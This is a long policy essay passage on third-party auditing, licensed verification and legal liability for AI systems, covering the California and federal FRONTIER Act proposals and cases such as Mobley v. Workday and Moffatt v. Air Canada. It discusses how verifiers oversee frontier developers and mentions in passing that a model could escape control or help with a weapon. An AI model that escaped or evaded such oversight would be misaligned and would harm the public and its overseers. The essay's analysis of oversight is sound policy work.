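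ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how a company manages its AI work: who is responsible for what, how it assesses risks, and how it reviews and corrects its procedures. A company can hire a certification body to check that it meets the standard. In a guide to the standard, Validaitor, which sells compliance software, tells companies to list the people and groups with an interest in their AI, work out what each requires, and decide which of those requirements to address. The developer of the hiring tool could list employers and regulators but leave out applicants with career gaps, and so have a well-organized management system for a tool that fails those applicants.

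ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the competence of certification bodies and for how they audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. This gives a buyer some reason to trust the certificate, but the certificate covers the company's management and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

Governments have also begun to write guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice for third-party evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. An auditor could use all of these documents and still have no agreed answer to how much help with a weapon is too much, which is the question the pathogen quiz raises.

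### Whether anyone can do the work

Critics of a mandate object that it would require companies to hire from a profession that barely exists. Brundage and colleagues concede much of this, writing that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not exist yet. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* found that few available resources for evaluating AI both cover the whole process and are ready to use.

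*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviewed 58 documents, selected from 4,259, about audits of how AI components, systems and their surroundings work together. It compared these audits with those in aviation, which have an independent external auditor and follow an established standard. Most of the AI audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents described more than 28 ways of auditing, aimed at 33 qualities.

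These figures are weaker evidence against a mandate than they look. The review covers one kind of audit, mostly in academic publications found by a search in late 2024, and about two-thirds of the documents propose a method without applying an existing one. It therefore shows what researchers were writing about, but is a poor guide to how many firms could audit a frontier developer in 2028. Davis and colleagues also suggest in the review that insiders play such a large part because they are the ones with access to the data, the models and the technical staff. Even the outside researchers who audited pymetrics could examine only one product because they could not get access to the others. If lack of access keeps outsiders away, a legal right of access should lead to more outside audits.

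The audits also don't require a large profession at first. If ten companies fell under the Illinois act and each bought an AAL-2 audit for $1 million, the market would be worth $10 million a year. No single firm needs every skill, because a large accounting firm could lead the audit and hire specialists in biosecurity or model testing. The act allows this by letting an auditor qualify through experience "employing or contracting with" people who have the technical expertise. Firms also had almost eighteen months to prepare between the signing of the law and the start of the audit duty. However, in such a small market, losing one of ten possible clients would hurt any auditor.

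Britain has chosen to build the auditing profession first. The government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need, as steps towards professional certification. It also includes an £11 million fund for new methods of checking AI systems, but doesn't require any company to have an audit. A report described in Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* similarly recommends that policymakers develop shared competency frameworks and professional standards for auditors.

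The British approach avoids a rush of unqualified auditors, but it gives auditors no right of access, so a developer with something to hide can refuse them. Illinois guarantees auditors clients and access without training them or approving them in advance. Its act requires "demonstrated competence", but the developer makes the first judgment of whether a firm has it, and the Attorney General's main remedy is to sue afterwards if the audit did not meet the law's requirements. Supporters of licensing want a public authority to decide which firms are competent before any developer can hire them.

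## The case for government-licensed private verifiers

The licensing authority could also set the result that verifiers must check for and let them choose how to check it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of recent US proposals, describes this kind of verification as a middle ground between self-assessment and direct government review.

The idea owes most to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, who calls it a regulatory market. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, argued that governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves have no public authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome and makes companies buy supervision from a licensed private regulator. Each company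 chooses its regulator, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcome and revokes the licences of those that don't.

For the hiring tool, the required outcome might be that no group making up at least 5% of applicants faces an error rate more than twice the overall rate. The tool would fail, because its 22% error rate for people with career gaps is 5.5 times its overall rate of 4%. The government could set this requirement without having thought of career gaps. One verifier might test only by sex, age and race and miss the problem, while another might search the CVs for any feature associated with a high error rate. If the government later retested some approved tools, it would learn whose method worked. A regulation with a fixed list of groups would give nobody a reason to look for problems in other groups.

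### What California enacted

The California Legislature adopted part of this design in SB 813. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An applicant must show its qualifications and set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and reaches its conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result.

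So verifiers choose their methods, as Hadfield proposed, but the law doesn't set an outcome for them to check. It also doesn't require anyone to hire them, so a developer can sell an AI system in California that no IVO has assessed. The agency must also set up working groups to help with the criteria, and the groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers will have a say in who is fit to assess those companies.

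The California Legislature's summaries of the bill's successive versions show that the 2025 version went much further. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications and to decertify those that fell short. A certificate would also have helped the developer in court, which would have given developers a reason to pay for one. The final law drops certification and most of that legal benefit. Developers will need some other reason to hire an IVO, such as a customer or insurer that requires it.

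The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This doesn't oblige developers to have audits.

Registered auditors must follow several rules of conduct:

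- They may not audit a system or process that they materially helped to design, build or run.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.
- The report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

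An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can start job talks as soon as their part in the audit ends. The act requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company, but not to the state or the public.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. If the agency upholds a complaint against a licensed accountant, the state accountancy board investigates it.

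Registration is much weaker than a licence, because the act doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before listing it. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", as Citizen Portal reported. She was criticising an earlier draft, but the final act only partly fixes the problem. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few such standards are available. Auditors must also print their registration number on their advertising. Buyers could easily mistake the number for a sign of approval, even though the state's website must explain that it isn't one.

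Virginia's legislators also considered verifiers in HB 797 and SB 384. Early versions of SB 384 would have created a licensing system, but the version enacted in 2026 only orders a state commission to study one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Justine Gluck, an analyst there, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and that she expects more rules to follow California's.

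### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is the most complete version of the idea. The bill would set an outcome and require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

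The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sorts them by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
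| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $15 billion on a model but earned only $4 billion would not need a licensed verifier. If it kept the model for its own research and earned almost nothing, it wouldn't even need the compliance audit. Revenue is a poor guide to danger in such cases, since a model can escape or help with a weapon before it has any customers. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power might therefore fall outside the bill altogether.

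The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, and the auditor needs no licence. The bill gives this auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents, so a developer would find it harder to argue that reading the documents is enough.

In the assessment for very large developers, the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. A compliance auditor would approve the developer that followed its own rule about the pathogen quiz, but a licensed verifier could find that the quiz doesn't measure the danger and recommend a better test. The assessment also covers the developer's internal use of its models.

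The verifier judges the developer against what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. This leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. A verifier that puts the chance of the accident at 2% gets an expected loss of $20 billion and passes the model. Another that puts it at 8% gets $80 billion and fails it. Neither has much data to support its estimate, and the definition doesn't specify whose benefits count.

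### Reports, referrals and licences

The verifier decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't delay it or press for changes before the government sees it. But the bill doesn't expressly stop a verifier from showing the developer a draft.

If the developer received a report on 1 March, it would have until 15 March to tell the verifier how it planned to carry out the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for the full text.

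New evidence can also overturn an earlier finding. A verifier that concludes a favourable finding no longer holds must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat an earlier one or to follow up a serious incident.

If the verifier finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier can't stop the model, but the Secretary can suspend or restrict it with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day final order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

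The bill is weaker on less urgent problems. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not responding to its report, but rejecting its recommendations isn't listed as a violation. The Under Secretary must make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap. If they don't, a developer could reply that it planned to do nothing, and the verifier could only record its disagreement for the government to read.

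To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole. It must also submit a plan that covers its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or it departs from its plan in a way that seriously weakens its work.

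A verifier also loses its licence if models it has verified fail to reach the required level of safety. It can keep the licence by showing that it reported the problem, that its recommendations would have solved it, and that the developer's failure to follow them was to blame. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. They have less reason to fear claims from injured people, since the bill would protect verifiers from most lawsuits. Under California's SB 813, the grounds for ending an IVO's designation include conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on its competence, but they don't specifically mention the failure of a system it approved.

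### The June draft and state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to undergo a review by a licensed verifier every six months. This single review combined the compliance audit and the adequacy assessment. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would have needed a licensed verifier under the draft, but would need at most a compliance audit under the July bill.

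In return, the proposal would have given developers some relief by barring states for three years from having or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most. The limit was much narrower than an earlier proposal for a ten-year halt to state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Laws on how people use AI systems would have stayed in force, though many state laws regulate development and use together.

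The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry resistance to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The July bill limits state law on fewer subjects, but the limit has no end date. On catastrophic risk, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" makes it unclear whether Illinois could still enforce its audit duty. California's two laws would probably survive, because SB 813 imposes no duties on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. State rules on bias audits for hiring tools would probably survive too, since the limit covers only catastrophic risk.

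None of this is law yet. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. A statement from Trahan's supporters in Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* calls the bill an updated version of the June draft's frontier provisions. Other AI bills have also moved slowly. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

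### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Developers would still choose their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. In the example of the trillion-dollar accident, a developer would prefer the verifier that puts the risk at 2%. Verifiers would know this, so competition might produce lower estimates instead of better methods. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

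Supporters of licensing can reply that developers would be choosing only among firms whose methods the government had already approved. An unlicensed auditor that goes easy on a client risks its reputation, whereas a licensed verifier could lose the right to do this work for anyone. But this threat works only if someone discovers the leniency. Suppose a verifier keeps approving models that together carry a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance that nothing happens for ten years is still about 82%:

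0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

For most of that time, the lenient verifier would look just as good as a strict one, and it would probably have more clients.

The Under Secretary can order a second assessment to test the findings of the first, so the government can check a verifier's work before a disaster happens. If verifiers knew such checks were frequent, leniency would be much riskier for them. But two honest verifiers can disagree about a rare event, so the Under Secretary would need to judge which was right.

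The scheme would be easier to run for hiring tools. A retest on 1,000 applicants with career gaps would reveal about 220 errors, and the government could quickly see which verifier had missed them. Regulatory markets work best when failures are common and easy to count, but the FRONTIER Act would use one for catastrophes that are rare and hard to predict.

The government could prevent developers from shopping for a lenient verifier by assigning verifiers itself. This would also end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark relied on to improve verification methods. Verifiers might still compete for assignments if the government gave more work to those that found the most serious problems.

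### Five companies and one government evaluator

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies would fall into the top tier. A verifier that served all five for equal fees and had no other work would get 20% of its income from each. If more verifiers shared these clients, each would depend even more on the ones it had. A verifier with one client paying $5 million a year would need more than $33 million in total income to keep that client's share below 15%, the higher of the usual limits in other professions. A big accounting firm could manage this easily, but a small group of AI specialists probably couldn't.

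A government evaluator wouldn't need to please any of the five, and it could start sooner. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. Verifiers must then apply, and once the first suitable one is licensed, existing top-tier developers have a year to hire a verifier. If that licence came six months after the rules, developers could wait until about two years after enactment, and the verifier's first report might take another six months. If no firm qualified, the one-year period would never begin. Government institutes already test some models, and a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the US government before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

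Defenders of private verifiers reply that private firms can pay specialists more than a government can, and can change their methods without waiting for an agency to revise its procedures. Several firms are also less likely to miss a problem than a single evaluator is. But to decide whether a verifier's plan is adequate, the Under Secretary also needs specialists who understand the tests well enough to find their flaws, and many of them could probably run the tests themselves. The bill allows expert panels to advise on licences, which would help, but the panels would draw on the same small pool of specialists.

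The other reply is that a government evaluator has conflicts of interest too. A government may want its country's developers to beat foreign rivals, buy their models for its armed forces, or want to punish a company that has criticised it. Private verifiers offer some protection because officials would have to influence several firms instead of one agency. But this protection is limited because the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who can grant and revoke every licence.

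The sponsors seem to have anticipated some of these problems. Their bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers have licences, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the industry. For five companies, a government evaluator with a legal right of access looks simpler, if it can hire the staff and withstand political pressure. The case for private verifiers would be much stronger if the law covered hundreds of developers, including those that sell hiring tools, because no single agency could easily assess them all.

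## The case for relying on liability: who pays when a faulty decision passed the checks

Liability doesn't depend on a supply of licensed verifiers, so it can cover any number of developers. Each company decides how much to test, and the law makes it pay if a faulty decision gets through and harms someone. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but no reason to take more expensive ones.

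For the career-gap errors in the hiring example, that party is the developer. It already had the 10,000 test results and could have sorted them once for all its customers, whereas each employer would have had to collect its own applications and pay recruiters to mark them. The employer can prevent other mistakes more cheaply, such as setting the cut-off score too high or leaving rejected applications unread. A good liability rule would therefore divide the cost between the developer and the employer.

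### Negligence

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone else. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

The hardest part of the rejected applicant's negligence claim is showing that anyone owed her a duty of care. Courts readily accept that a company must take care not to injure strangers physically, but they are much more reluctant to impose a duty when the harm is only financial or emotional. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law protects people from such losses only in narrow circumstances. The applicant's claim would therefore probably fail against both the developer and the employer, however careless they had been.

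A physical injury would be different. Suppose the developer also sells a triage tool, which determines how soon emergency patients see a doctor. It is wrong about 4% of patients overall but 22% of those with a particular condition. A patient with that condition has a stroke after the tool puts her at the back of the queue. The developer and the hospital would probably both owe her a duty of care.

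Breach means taking less care than a reasonable company would. The developer failed to compare error rates between groups for either tool, though it had the data. The employer and the hospital relied on a single figure from the seller and may have let the tools' decisions stand without review.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The patient needs medical evidence that earlier treatment would have prevented her harm. The applicant lost only an interview. If the employer interviews eight people for each job, her chance of getting it was about one in eight, so she could not show that she would probably have been hired.

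Damage means an actual loss, such as medical bills or lost wages. If both companies were careless, a court can divide the loss between them, and in some places the claimant can collect all of it from either one.

### Why passing one's own test is not a defence

The developer would point out that its tool's error rate was below 5%. This is some evidence of care, since a company that never tested would be in a worse position. But the developer chose the 5% limit, and a court can decide that a reasonable company would have tested more, even if every competitor used the same test.

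The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges and a cargo of coal in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. They had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care the law requires. Custom is therefore evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive.

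Connecticut has a similar rule for discrimination claims. Since 1 October 2026, employers there cannot defend themselves by blaming an automated tool, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose a test of error rates by subgroup costs $20,000, and without it there is a 10% chance of a $1 million loss:

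B = $20,000 < P × L = 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Skipping the test would be negligent, assuming the test would certainly find the fault and fixing the fault would cost nothing. If the test had a 50% chance of finding the fault, it would prevent an expected loss of $50,000 and would still be worth buying, but it would not be worth buying if the chance were below 20%.

With the same figures, liability can fail to make the developer run the test. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its expected cost is $10,000, so it saves money by skipping the test, even though a court would call that negligent. If the $1 million loss is spread over 220 applicants, each has lost about $4,500, which is rarely enough to justify a separate lawsuit. The effect of liability therefore depends heavily on whether the applicants can sue together.

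### Defective products

Product liability applies to businesses that sell a defective product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective when it left the seller, that the defect caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law covers, usually physical injury or damage to property. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle. The seller is liable even if it took every care. The hiring tool has no such defect, because every copy works as the developer built it.
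- A design defect affects every copy. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, while others ask whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. A version retrained to treat career gaps fairly could serve as the alternative.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a risk that the seller knew of or should have known of. The developer gave employers the 4% figure and never mentioned the 22%.

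Claims about design and warnings often resemble negligence claims, because the court compares the cost of a safer product with the harm it would have prevented. The employer and the hospital didn't sell the tools, so claimants would normally have to sue them for negligence instead.

The applicant has the same problem as before, since product liability seldom covers a purely financial loss. The patient could claim if the court accepts that software is a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether it is. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

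### *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination law can help some applicants whom negligence and product liability don't protect. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

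His main argument is disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. He must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity, but he doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. An employer can defend a practice by showing a sufficient business reason for it.

Workday wasn't Mobley's prospective employer, but the discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a software vendor could be one. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that an agent can be liable in its own right if employers delegate their traditional functions to it. Those functions include rejecting candidates. The judge distinguished software that merely applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part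 in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim against Workday proceed provisionally as a collective action that people over 40 could choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a low standard of proof, and its only immediate effect was to have applicants notified of the case. Workday argued that its customers use the tools in different ways. The judge replied that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question common to all of them, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations.

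A ruling in June 2026 separated the vendor's liability from its customers' under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge reasoned that an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities. The ruling also let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can use signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. An applicant whose fourteen-month gap was due to illness could make a similar argument, and one who had been caring for a child might claim sex discrimination, but one who had been travelling probably couldn't bring a claim.

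The court is still some way from deciding whether the tools discriminate. Workday argues that federal age-discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reported that the company relies on decisions by two federal appeals courts. In July 2026 the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal on this issue, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

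The plaintiffs have since asked to bring their other claims as class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, thousands of people would each have to decide whether their claim is worth a separate lawsuit.

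### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A deployer can also be liable for what its system tells customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this in February 2024, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The correct policy on another page didn't excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to know which page to trust. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

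This is one of the narrow circumstances in which negligence law covers a financial loss. Moffatt was a customer who had relied on a false statement from the airline, and he had a screenshot of it. None of this is true of the rejected applicant. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its answer to the airline's main argument is persuasive. California has gone further. As Ramakrishnan notes, a statute there now bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

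### What contracts can and can't shift

A developer and its customer can agree in advance how to share losses. A liability cap limits what one can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses if outsiders sue.

Suppose the employer pays $60,000 a year for the hiring tool, the contract caps the developer's liability at that amount, and applicants win $1 million from the employer. The employer can recover $60,000 and bears the other $940,000. If the chance of this was 10%, the developer's expected cost was $6,000, so the $20,000 subgroup test wasn't worth buying for the developer. The contract has moved most of the loss away from the developer, which could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

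A well-informed employer might accept the cap only in return for a lower price or proof of subgroup testing. But an employer that has seen only the 4% figure has little idea what risk it is accepting.

The cap doesn't bind the applicants, who never agreed to it. If the law makes the developer directly liable to them, as the *Mobley* plaintiffs argue, they can claim their full loss from the developer. An indemnity might let the developer recover the money from the employer, but if the employer is bankrupt, the developer still has to pay. The companies' contract also can't help an applicant who has no legal claim. Applicants can lose some protection through their own agreements, though, for example if a job site's terms require private arbitration.

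### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them online. Free and open-source software is exempt if it isn't supplied as part of a commercial activity.

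A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't need to prove carelessness. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A deployer is not usually liable under the directive, but it can be liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control.

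The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Two mechanisms make this easier. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
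- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the claimant has established a defect and her damage is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will then presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

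Suppose a European hospital bought the triage tool in 2027. The patient could show that the tool ranked her as non-urgent despite clear symptoms, and ask for the developer's test results by condition. She would have strong evidence of a defect if the developer disclosed the 22% error rate, and the court would presume a defect if it refused. But she couldn't yet rely on a breach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

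The directive does not compensate the rejected applicant. It covers individuals for death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Its recitals specify that financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone does not create liability under it. National and EU discrimination laws still apply, but an applicant who claims under them cannot use the directive's rules on evidence.

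A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order deployers as well as developers to disclose information about high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools. A company that refused would have been presumed to have breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved a breach and showed that it had probably influenced the system's output, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the output.

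The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case the proposal would make easier. However, the proposal would not have created any new right to compensation, so the applicant would still have needed a claim under national law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

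### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, ending the dispute over whether software counts as a product. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Federal and state attorneys general could sue too. A deployer that substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it could be liable as if it were the developer.

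The bill goes further than the EU directive in two ways that matter for the hiring tool. It counts financial injury as harm, so a lost job could qualify. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, which could invalidate the $60,000 cap. The applicant would still have to prove that the tool was defective and had cost her the job. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and it will lapse when the session ends in January.

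### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Many legal scholars think negligence law is a poor fit for AI and want stricter rules. One option is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Another is vicarious liability, which would hold the developer responsible for a model's "torts" as an employer is for an employee's. Ramakrishnan prefers to improve negligence law and keep it as the main rule for general-purpose models.

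One reason to rely on negligence is that it can cover any careless conduct that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. Product liability generally depends on a commercial sale, so it would miss much of the harm from a model that a company used only internally or that thieves stole from a poorly guarded server.

Another reason is that developers receive only part of the benefit from their models. Suppose a model would bring society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer would earn $20 million, and would cause $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it, and society would lose a net gain of $70 million. Under negligence, a careful developer could release it, but people harmed despite reasonable care would get no compensation. Supporters of strict liability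 could also reply that developers would have a stronger reason to find new precautions if they paid for all the harm.

Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law often gives no remedy for financial or emotional harm, even if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Courts could fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release models that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

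The other gap is that the injured person has to prove the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan wants a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which clearly flawed behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, would be enough to put the case before a jury. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken care.

These changes would help the defrauded customer much more than the job applicant. A recruiter who rejects someone over a career gap generally doesn't commit a crime or an intentional wrong. One mistaken rejection doesn't look like a malfunction either, since even a good tool makes some. The flaw appears only when someone compares error rates across many applicants, and the developer holds most of that data.

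### Hard proof, insolvency and harm too large to compensate

The *Mobley* plaintiffs have had trouble getting such data, even with experienced lawyers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Lawyer-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the tests were for legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand it from them. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The plaintiffs won access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools to hire.

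Privilege may encourage companies to test, because a bad result is less likely to end up in court. But it also keeps the result from the people the system harmed and gives companies a reason not to share it with regulators.

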